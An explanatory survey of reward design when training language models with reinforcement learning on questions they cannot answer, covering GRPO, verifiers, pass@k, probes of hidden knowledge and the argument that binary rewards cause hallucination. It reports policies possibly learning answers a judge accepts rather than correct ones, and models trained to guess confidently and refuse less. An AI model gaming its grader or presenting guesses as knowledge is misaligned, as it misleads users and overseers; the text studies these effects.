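# Reward design for tasks where a language model lacks the needed knowledge or skill

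## How reward trains a language model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and making high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models apply it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text from a very large body of documents, and it has brought clear gains in mathematics and programming. Its effect is harder to predict when a model lacks the knowledge or skill a task requires. How attempts are scored then determines whether the model learns to guess, give a partly right answer, admit ignorance or state how sure it is.

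One question in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The answer is Michio Sugeno. A model that never learned this can guess correctly, guess wrongly, or abstain, for example by replying "I don't know". Models differ widely in how often they abstain. In their tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly, got 60.8% wrong and abstained on 1.0%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly, got 36.1% wrong and abstained on 35.0%. Sonnet's share of correct answers was about nine percentage points lower than GPT-4o's, and its share of wrong answers was almost 25 points lower, so the models probably differed mostly in what they did when unsure.

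Researchers call the model under training the policy. For each question, the policy is a probability distribution over answers. It might give Sugeno 1% of the time, other names 70% of the time and "I don't know" the remaining 29%, and training shifts these percentages. A rollout is one answer sampled from the distribution, together with any reasoning that precedes it, and the reward is the number the rollout receives.

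### The question sets

Five sets of questions recur in the experiments on factual knowledge.

- Natural Questions consists of real, anonymised Google queries. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Questions*, had annotators look for each answer on a Wikipedia page, and released 307,373 training examples.
- TriviaQA holds about 95,000 questions by trivia enthusiasts, which Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, collected from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites.
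- PopQA, which *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced, has some 14,000 questions built from entries in the Wikidata database, many of them about people and works that few readers look up.
- SimpleQA has 4,326 questions with a single undisputed answer. Its writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong.
- CRAG has 4,409 questions on finance, sports, music, film and general topics. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *CRAG*, stored up to 50 web pages with each question, so that researchers can test a model with or without documents.

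The sets differ widely in difficulty. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on the first four sets closed-book (without access to documents or search). Before any reinforcement learning, it answered 64% of TriviaQA correctly, 30% of Natural Questions, 24% of PopQA and 5% of SimpleQA. Results on TriviaQA therefore mostly concern facts that such a model can produce, whereas it can't produce most of the facts in SimpleQA.

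### Verifiers

A verifier is the program that determines the reward by comparing a rollout with a reference answer. The simplest kind is exact match, which accepts a rollout only if its text equals the reference answer. It would reject "Professor Sugeno" if the reference answer were "Sugeno". *When Not to Trust Language Models* uses a looser rule for PopQA, counting an answer as correct if any stretch of it equals an accepted answer. This rule is reasonable for evaluating a model that wasn't trained against it, but it would be a poor reward, because an answer that listed twenty names would earn the full reward if one of them was right.

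The alternative is a judge model, a second language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the rollout, and returns a grade. SimpleQA's judge chooses between correct, incorrect and not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers, 100 from each grade, and disagreed with the judge on two. The instructions to a judge can be quite short. The prompt in *Cortex* (2026) defines the same three grades in one sentence each and has the judge answer with a single letter. For CRAG, Yang and colleagues try exact match first and use a judge only when that fails. They average over two judges, because a model may favour its own output, and convert the grades into scores of 1 for an accurate answer, 0 for a missing one and -1 for an incorrect one.

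Whether training works can depend on the choice of verifier. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang et al.) trained three small models on Natural Questions, once with exact match as the reward and once with a judge. Two of them were OLMo-2-7B, whose developers publish its training data, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly.

| Reward in training | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
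|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30.15 | 22.79 | 21.42 |
| Exact match | 32.12 | 24.15 | 25.12 |
| Judge model | 46.39 | 36.91 | 34.12 |

Exact match gives no reward to right answers in unexpected wording, which leaves few rewarded rollouts to learn from. In the last row, the judge used for the reward, Qwen2.5-72B, also graded the test, so the policies might have learned to produce answers that the judge accepts rather than correct ones. Yang and colleagues compared the judge's grades with human grades on 200 outputs. The grades agreed 92% of the time, rising from 89% before training to 95% after it, and the judge accepted no answer that the humans rejected. This makes the concern much less serious, but only some of the 200 outputs were wrong answers, so the check can't rule out that the judge wrongly accepts a few percent of them.

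Judges also differ in how they distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. Wei and colleagues' grading instructions for SimpleQA count any answer that contradicts the reference as incorrect, even if it is hedged. In their example, the question is which Dutch player scored from open play in the 2022 World Cup match against Argentina (Wout Weghorst), and "Weghorst, and I think van Dijk, but I am not totally sure" is incorrect. The revised instructions in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) count a hedged answer as not attempted if it offers several candidates without settling on one. If errors and abstentions receive different rewards, a policy trained under the first rule would learn to avoid such hedges, while one trained under the second might learn to use them.

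Which model acts as the judge seems to matter less than the instructions it gets. In *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three large models graded Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, and the share of wrong answers was between 42.9% and 45.3%.

### Showing the answer and scoring attempts

Supervised fine-tuning, the usual alternative to reinforcement learning, trains the model directly on the reference answer. The training data pairs the Rosenblatt question with "Michio Sugeno", and each update raises the probability of those words. Training minimises -log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *x* is the question, *y* is the reference answer and *p* is the probability that the model gives to that answer. In reinforcement learning, only the verifier has access to the reference answer. The policy generates its own attempts and receives a numerical reward for each.

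*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from DeepSeek, describes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with one formula. Each update changes the log-probability of an answer by an amount proportional to a weight. In supervised fine-tuning, the answer comes from the data set and the weight is always 1. In reinforcement learning, the answer comes from the policy and the weight depends on the reward, so it can be negative. So supervised fine-tuning can push the model towards a name it would never have produced, but reinforcement learning can reinforce "Michio Sugeno" only if some rollout contains it.

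On new questions, reinforcement learning can work better than showing the model the answer. In *Beyond Reasoning*, supervised fine-tuning on Natural Questions lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on the test questions from 30.15% to 29.45%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 46.39%. The comparison favors reinforcement learning, however, because Yang and colleagues removed every test question about a fact that also occurred in the training data, and supervised fine-tuning is meant for teaching a model particular facts.

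### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Most of the experiments on this subject use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeekMath introduced. It works as follows.

1. Take a question and sample a group of *G* rollouts from the current policy. DeepSeekMath used 64 per question.
2. Score every rollout, which gives the rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G.
3. Turn each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the rollout lies above or below its group: *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ - mean(*r*)) / std(*r*), where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
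4. Adjust the model's weights so that every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token in a rollout with a negative advantage becomes less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.
5. Sample new rollouts from the updated policy and repeat.

A clipping rule limits the fourth step. If several updates reuse the same rollouts, moving a token's probability further in the favoured direction no longer raises the objective once that probability has changed by more than a set fraction.

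GRPO's main saving comes in the third step, where it avoids training a second model. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a model of about the same size to predict the reward, and compares each rollout's reward with that prediction. GRPO uses the group's average instead. The results on factual questions don't seem to depend on this choice. When *Beyond Reasoning* replaced GRPO with PPO, accuracy on Natural Questions changed by less than two points for each of the three models. *DeepSeekMath* took its scores from a trained reward model, which estimates quality, while the factual experiments mostly used a verifier instead.

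Suppose the policy produces eight rollouts for the Rosenblatt question. One names Sugeno, two decline to answer and five name somebody else. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. The mean reward is 1/8 = 0.125. The variance is 0.125 × 0.875 = 0.109, and its square root, the population standard deviation, is 0.33.

| Rollout | Number | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
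|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | +0.875 | +2.65 |
| Abstention | 2 | 0 | -0.125 | -0.38 |
| Wrong | 5 | 0 | -0.125 | -0.38 |

(The sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, would give +2.47 and -0.35.) The update pushes the probability of the correct rollout up strongly and the probability of each of the other seven down weakly. An abstention gets the same reward as a wrong name, so the policy has no reason to prefer "I don't know" to a guess; separating the two would take a third reward value. The formula also gives a lucky guess the same advantage as correct recall. If the policy picked Sugeno at random from a list of famous engineers, the whole rollout still gets +2.65, including any bad reasoning that led to the name.

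Some papers use rewards of +1 and -1 instead of 1 and 0, as *TruthRL* (Wei et al.) does for its binary reward. This doesn't change the advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift or stretch of the scale. The advantages do depend on how rare success is. If a share *p* of the group is correct, each correct rollout has an advantage of √((1-*p*)/*p*) and each incorrect one has -√(*p*/(1-*p*)). At *p* = 1/2 these are +1 and -1. With seven correct rollouts out of eight, each correct one gets +0.38 and the incorrect one gets -2.65. GRPO thus gives more weight to each rollout whose outcome is less common for the question.

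If all eight rollouts are wrong, every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and every rollout has an advantage of zero. (Strictly, the formula gives 0/0, which implementations usually avoid by adding a tiny constant to the standard deviation.) The reward then has no effect on the policy for that question. The same happens when every rollout is correct, but in that case the policy has little left to learn.

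Groups without a correct answer are common when the policy rarely knows the answer. If the policy answers correctly with probability *q*, a group of *G* rollouts contains no correct answer with probability (1-*q*)^*G*. At *q* = 1%, that happens in 92% of groups of eight and 53% of groups of 64. The SimpleQA results in *Beyond Reasoning* are consistent with this calculation. The three models scored between 3.6% and 5.4% before reinforcement learning and between 3.9% and 4.7% after it. Yang and colleagues attribute this result to the scarcity of rewarded rollouts.

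### The KL penalty

A policy that chases reward without restraint can drift a long way from ordinary language, or find answers that fool the scorer. GRPO therefore subtracts a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The comparison is with a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it stood at the start of training. For each token, *DeepSeekMath* computes

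*ρ* - log *ρ* - 1, where *ρ* = (reference model's probability) / (policy's probability),

and multiplies it by a coefficient, 0.04 in that paper. The expression is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. Doubling a token's probability costs 0.193 × 0.04, or about 0.008, and a tenfold increase costs about 0.056. With advantages of the order of 1, this is a gentle pull rather than a barrier, but it acts on every token of every rollout. That includes rollouts with zero advantage. On a question that the policy never answers correctly, the KL penalty is the only part of the objective still at work, and it draws the policy back towards where it began.

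The reference model can change during training. In DeepSeekMath's iterative version, training runs in rounds, and each round uses the latest policy as its new reference. This lets the policy move further from its starting point over the whole run.

### Measuring with pass@k

Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Researchers report it because accuracy on a single attempt doesn't show how close a policy is to an answer it usually misses. If a policy has a 2% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 - 0.98^*k*, which is 2% for one attempt, 48% for 32 and 99% for 256.

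Pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts at a question succeeds, also matters for training. When the model trains on groups of eight attempts per question, pass@8 over the training set estimates the share of groups that contain a success to reinforce.

Pass@k also helps to distinguish solving more problems from solving the same problems more reliably. *DeepSeekMath* reports it alongside maj@k, which checks whether the most frequent of the *k* answers is right. On two sets of mathematics problems, reinforcement learning raised maj@k but not pass@k. The model answered correctly more often on problems it could already sometimes solve, but the number of problems it could solve at all stayed about the same.

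A high pass@k on factual questions doesn't necessarily show that a model knows the answers, because repeated guessing also raises it. *When Not to Trust Language Models* notes that when a question has few possible answers, models often give the most common one, such as red for a question about colour. A model that knows only that the answer is a colour will probably name the right one at least once in 256 attempts.

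## What it means for a model to lack a capability

A model that names the wrong winner of the 2010 Rosenblatt Award may never have learned the right one. It may also have learned the name but almost never produce it, or produce it only on some attempts. If the question had left out the year, no single name would have been right. An accuracy score counts all of these cases as errors, but they need different remedies.

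| Case | Example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| The fact or skill is absent | No training text linked Sugeno to the award | Acquisition through further training, a search tool, or abstention |
| The model holds it but rarely produces it | "Sugeno" comes up once in 500 attempts | Elicitation, for example by prompting, reasoning before the answer, or reward |
| The model produces it unreliably | "Sugeno" comes up in 40% of attempts | Reward for correct attempts |
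| The question has no answer or lacks information | "Who received the Rosenblatt Award?", with no year | Abstention, or asking for the missing detail |

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish absent facts from inaccessible ones. In their view, absent facts call for larger models or wider pretraining data, while inaccessible facts call for changes after pretraining, which is when reinforcement learning takes place.

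Producing an answer rarely and producing it unreliably differ only in degree, and for GRPO the boundary between them depends on the group size. With eight rollouts per group, an answer that the policy gives 40% of the time appears in nearly every group, while an answer that it gives once in 500 attempts appears in fewer than 2% of groups.

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a question as answerable if the information provided supports exactly one answer. Read strictly, this also rules out "name a river in France", so the definition suits only questions that ask for one particular thing. The models tested abstained on between 18.6% and 41.4% of the unanswerable questions. After reinforcement learning on such questions, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking recognised in its reasoning that information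 was missing 77.8% of the time but abstained only 63.6% of the time, so it sometimes noticed the problem without abstaining, a failure that more knowledge would not fix.

### Repeated sampling

The most direct test for a missing fact is to ask the same question many times and count the correct answers. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang and colleagues drew 128 samples per question. If a model answers correctly with probability *q* on each attempt, the probability that all 128 samples are wrong is (1-*q*)^128. Setting this to 5% gives *q* = 1 - 0.05^(1/128), or about 2.3%. A count of zero therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the model succeeds on fewer than about 2.3% of attempts, so it might still answer correctly 1% of the time.

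| Chance of success per attempt | All 128 samples miss | At least one success in 40 rollouts | At least one success in 160 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 5% | 61% | 98% |
| 1% | 28% | 33% | 80% |
| 0.5% | 53% | 18% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 88% | 4% | 15% |

If a model has a 0.5% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, the test's 128 samples will probably all miss the answer, but 160 training rollouts (say, groups of 16 over ten passes through the data) will probably include it. With 1,000 such questions, the test would label about 527 as never answered, and training would still produce a correct rollout for about 290 of those. Yang and colleagues used only 40 rollouts per question, five in each of eight passes. The calculation assumes that the probability stays fixed, but training on other questions may raise it. After reinforcement learning, their models answered 6% to 13%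 of the test questions that all 128 earlier samples had missed, although the training data didn't contain those facts.

Taking more samples lowers the upper bound on a model's success rate when every sample is wrong, but slowly. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 samples per question, which lowers the bound to 0.3%. Every sample was wrong for 56% of their questions. They chose questions whose answers are hard to guess, about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, so that few successes would be lucky guesses.

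The verifier also affects which facts a model appears to lack. When Gekhman and colleagues checked their judge model against human labels, they found that exact match would have recognised only 19% to 40% of the correct answers, depending on question type. Exact match would therefore have counted many facts that the models did produce as never produced.

A count of zero correct answers also applies only to the mode in which the model was tested. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) used models that can answer with or without reasoning first, and drew up to 100 samples in each mode. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model and data set, and in some cases nearly doubled it, even though most questions asked for a single fact and needed no deduction. Some of the benefit didn't depend on the content of the reasoning. When they replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash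 with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 26.2%, against 20.6% without reasoning. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the extra computation seems to matter. A model that never produces an answer in 100 direct attempts may therefore still produce it when allowed to reason first.

### Probes of internal states

Sampling can't show whether a model holds an answer that it never gives. Researchers look for such answers with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states (the vectors the model computes as it processes text) and predicts, for example, whether an answer is correct.

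*Inside-Out* defines knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Each answer to a question gets a score, and the model's knowledge *K* is the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher. *K* = 1 means that every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. The scores can come from the model's visible output or from a probe. For the output-based scores, Gekhman and colleagues used the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is right. A model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a clearly higher average *K* than any output-based score.

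One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The table shows how the candidates scored with Google's Gemma-2-9B.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
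| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| *K* | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model's most likely answer by far was BMW, and it never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

The full experiment covered about 1,700 test questions and three models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe, a linear classifier, on 2,000 other questions per model. It beat every output-based score for all three models on all four types of question. The relative gap in *K* averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma, so hidden knowledge varies considerably between models of similar size.

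They also added the reference answer to the candidates whenever the model hadn't produced it. In 9% of all questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct, but the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate. This was about one in six of the questions on which every sample failed. The figure was 7.2% of all questions under a stricter test, which also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1%.

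The 9% is probably not an exact count of facts the models hold, since some of it may be luck. The Volvo question had only four distinct wrong answers, so a random ordering would rank the added correct answer first a fifth of the time. In the probe's training data, each correct example matched the reference answer word for word, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely outputs more common. The probe might therefore have learned to favour answers worded like references, and the added answers were references. A high rank also doesn't necessarily mean the probe was confident that an answer was correct. In the Volvo example, it gave every candidate less than a 50% chance of being correct.

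Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used probes to detect errors in four models across ten data sets. Their main finding was that the signal is strongest at the part of the response that makes the answer right or wrong, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". They measured success by the chance that a probe scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a probe at the answer itself reached 0.85, compared with 0.71 for a probe at the last generated token and 0.75 for the best measure based on output probabilities. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the advantage over output probabilities was smaller, 0.83 against 0.79.

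They also sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and sorted the questions by the pattern of errors. Probes trained on the hidden states behind a single answer predicted fairly well (0.84 to 0.90) whether the model would give more than ten different answers, but they were much worse (0.59 to 0.67) at predicting whether it would keep giving the same wrong one. This suggests that a probe partly measures uncertainty, and detecting that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply the right one.

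When Orgad and colleagues let the probe pick one of the 30 answers, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions with plenty of room for improvement, including those that the model mostly got wrong but sometimes got right. Over all the questions in *Inside-Out*, picking from 1,000 samples with a probe raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates.

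A probe can also fail when the model has the knowledge, because the probe was trained on the wrong examples. Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained on one task rarely did better than the model's output probabilities on another, except when the two tasks needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

The opposite error is more worrying for claims of hidden knowledge. *Not One Belief* (2026) points out that a probe can learn the task from its training data instead of revealing what the model encodes. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that, for answers a model had generated, ten simple features of the visible text did at least as well as hidden-state probes. It also reports that rough rules for labelling answers as correct created a false signal. This labelling problem bears more on Orgad and colleagues, who used such rules for most of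 their data sets, than on *Inside-Out*, whose judge was over 99% accurate. *Inside-Out* also compares answers to the same question, so its probe can't succeed merely by telling easy questions from hard ones.

### Prompts that guide recall

Some apparently hidden facts may only need a better prompt. Calderon and colleagues test whether a model holds a fact by giving it the Wikipedia text that leads up to the fact and having it either continue the text or answer a question placed at the end. The model passes if it is right more than half the time on either task. To count as knowing the fact, it must also answer four questions without the text, two in the original direction (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

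On 2,150 facts, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini-3-Pro held 95% to 98% by this test, but failed to recall a quarter to a third of the facts without reasoning first. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because holding a fact takes one success out of two and knowing it takes four out of four. But the test separates two kinds of failure, since reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that such models held but couldn't recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of those they didn't appear to hold. The figures may not apply to facts outside Wikipedia, because developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training.

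A helpful prompt can give the answer away. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a test that supplies only the first token of the answer and compares the result with what happens when the first token is wrong but matches in answer type and prior probability. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues collected the facts that Gemini-2.5-Flash had recalled while reasoning and put them in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain from reasoning. They had removed statements that tied the reference answer, or the model's own answer, to the question, but the answer could still appear in other statements, so the prompt may have contained hints.

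Failure under a plain prompt is also weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that even models trained to reason don't do their best reasoning on factual questions by default. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025), a model trailed a reasoning model by 23.7 points, and prompts that guided it through a hierarchy of medical codes cut the gap to 7.5 points.

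### Counts in training text

A model should lack any fact that never occurred in its training text, unless it can infer the fact. Zhang and colleagues used this idea to find unseen facts for two Qwen3 models. They searched large text collections for passages containing both a question's subject and its answer. They kept the questions that had no such passage and that the model also failed in three runs.

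Both parts of this test are imprecise. Alibaba hasn't released Qwen3's training data, so the search has to use other text collections. A search for names can miss a fact that the text states under another spelling or in another language, and it can count a passage that mentions both names without connecting them. Three failures are weak evidence that the model can't answer, since by the same calculation as before they are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%. A model that answers correctly 30% of the time fails three runs in a row about a third of the time.

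If a fact appears only a few times in the training data, that is weak evidence that a large model lacks it. Calderon and colleagues used page views to estimate how common a fact is. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the common ones. Rarity mostly made facts harder to recall. In smaller models such as Gemma3-4B, it also made them much less likely to be stored.

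### Hard cases

A model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly without knowing the answers. With four options, a model that guesses at random gets at least one of eight attempts right 90% of the time. A model with a fixed preference may pick the correct option every time by luck, so only its results across many questions can show whether it has the knowledge. Zhang and colleagues asked for the meanings of 94 patent codes, with four options each. Qwen3-8B without reasoning got about 25 right, while random guessing would average 23.5. With a guided prompt it got 35, a score that guessing would reach less than 1% of the time. But a model that knew 15 codes and guessed the other 79 would also average about 35, with about 20 of those correct by luck.

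A model may correctly predict an event that happened after its training data ends. If one candidate was far ahead in the polls, a model might name the winner of a later election on most attempts, and a probe might rank that name first. Under the ranking definition in *Inside-Out*, the model would count as knowing the result. Neither sampling nor probing can distinguish a good forecast from a memory, so the date the training data ends is a better guide to whether the model lacks the knowledge. The remedy is search or abstention. Questions about the "current" holder of a title are also a problem, because the model may give an answer that was right when its data ended but no longer is. Calderon and colleagues excluded facts that change over time, and Zhang and colleagues chose patent codes meant to stay the same across recent editions.

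A model may also manage each step of a task but not the whole. In one task from *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, an ant moves north, south, east or west on a grid, and the model judges a claim about where it ends up without writing out the steps. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's output 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. On long paths, both fell close to chance (0.58 and 0.54), so there was almost no hidden answer to elicit. The model therefore lacks the skill when it must work silently, but it might succeed if it could write down each position.

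Comparing a model's success on a full task with its success on single steps helps to classify its failures. If a model gets 95% of single moves right and its errors are independent, it should complete about 36% of 20-move paths. If it completes close to 36%, the problem is probably unreliable single moves, which more practice on them could improve. If it completes far fewer, it lacks something else, such as a way to keep track of its position.

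## Rewarding only correct answers

Binary reward gives a wrong answer the same score as "I don't know." It usually makes models more accurate, but it also makes guessing the better strategy whenever a model is unsure.

The accuracy gains can be large in mathematics as well as on Natural Questions. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compares DeepSeek-R1, which went through large-scale reinforcement learning, with DeepSeek-V3, which did not. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and V3 solved 39.2%.

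Encouraging guesses also gives training more correct answers to reinforce. Suppose a policy abstains in 90% of its rollouts on a question and is right in 10% of its attempts. Only 1% of its rollouts are correct, so about 8% of groups of eight rollouts contain a correct one. If the policy always attempted the question, 57% of groups would. Training can rarely reinforce facts the policy recalls unreliably if the policy abstains too readily, and binary reward discourages such abstention.

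### The guessing argument

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this incentive helps explain why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

1. The grader gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know".
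2. A model that doesn't know the answer can still name a candidate, which has some probability *p* > 0 of being correct.
3. Guessing therefore scores *p* on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is the better policy however small *p* is.
4. Developers optimise models for scores of this kind, or use them to decide which models and methods to keep.
5. So the habit of guessing survives the later stages of training.

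Steps 1 to 3 are simple arithmetic. A random guess at a birthday is right once in 365 attempts, which is still better than zero.

The same incentive exists in GRPO. In the earlier group of eight, with one correct rollout, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the six attempts had an average advantage of +0.13 and the abstentions had -0.38, so the update favours attempting the question over abstaining, even though most attempts were wrong.

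When no rollout in the group is correct, the reward favours neither guessing nor abstaining on that question. But the same weights determine when the model says "I don't know" across all questions, so a policy that learns to attempt questions it sometimes gets right will probably also attempt more of the questions it never gets right.

Step 4 is the easiest to dispute. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, concedes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, raises the objection that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all improved abstention through training for honesty, while the main benchmarks stayed the same. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on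 SimpleQA. o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained more and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. The example supports the argument because accuracy ranks the model that guesses more first, but it also weakens the argument because OpenAI released the more cautious model anyway.

Ravikumar replies that training models to reason still reduces abstention. He cites a test by Kirichenko and colleagues on 20 data sets, in which abstention fell by 24% on average, though they compared only two pairs of models.

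The argument is stronger when the binary score is itself the training reward, because step 4 then holds by design. It still predicts only the direction of the change, not its size. Training may stop long before the policy guesses every time, and the KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point.

A user may want the model to guess, for example when the answer is easy to check. Binary reward suits that case, but it does harm when a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

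### The separate claim about pretraining

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues also show that errors can arise from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, regardless of how answers are scored. Their statistical result is that a model trained on error-free text will still generate errors if its probabilities match the frequencies in that text.

The proof turns the model into a classifier. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid ones from the training distribution and half of them errors picked at random. Count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. The model's rate of generating errors is then at least

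2 × (classifier's error rate) - |*V*|/|*E*| - *δ*,

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements and *δ* measures miscalibration. More exactly, *δ* is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the probability that they have in the training distribution.

Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". A model that spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates gives each one 1/365. This is below the classifier's threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is right about the errors but wrong about the valid half, so its error rate is 50%. The bound is then 100% - 0.5% = 99.5%, which is consistent with 364 of 365 random dates being wrong.

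The result gives a rule of thumb for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts that appear only once is an estimate of how many more are missing from the text. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

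The 20% is approximate because the theorem subtracts several terms from it. The largest is (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* for *N* training examples. With a million examples, this term is 11.8 percentage points, which lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate to less than 8%. With 100 million, it is 1.5 points.

The result's assumptions also limit where it applies. Each answer must be random and independent of all others, which is reasonable for birthdays but less so for a person's native language, since the name is often a clue. The model must also be calibrated, and reinforcement learning can undo calibration. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed database of answers, which replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the paper, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical".

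The guessing argument is about whether a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. A new reward can change that, even though it can't add what pretraining left out.

### Refusals after reinforcement learning

If binary reward teaches a general habit of answering, models should abstain less often even on questions that have no answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this on four small models. They trained each with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

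Refusals fell for all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini made these versions through edits such as deleting a necessary number or making a condition vague. Only "I don't know" earned the reward on these problems. The table compares the models after ordinary training with the same models after training on the mixture. GSM8K is a set of answerable school mathematics problems.

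| Model | Refusals, unanswerable word problems | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |

The smallest model barely responded to the 10% mixture and needed 30%. On harder problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, accuracy fell by between 3 and 10 points. Some of that loss may come from bad training data. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's altered problems and found that about 13% were faulty, so training sometimes rewarded a refusal it shouldn't have.

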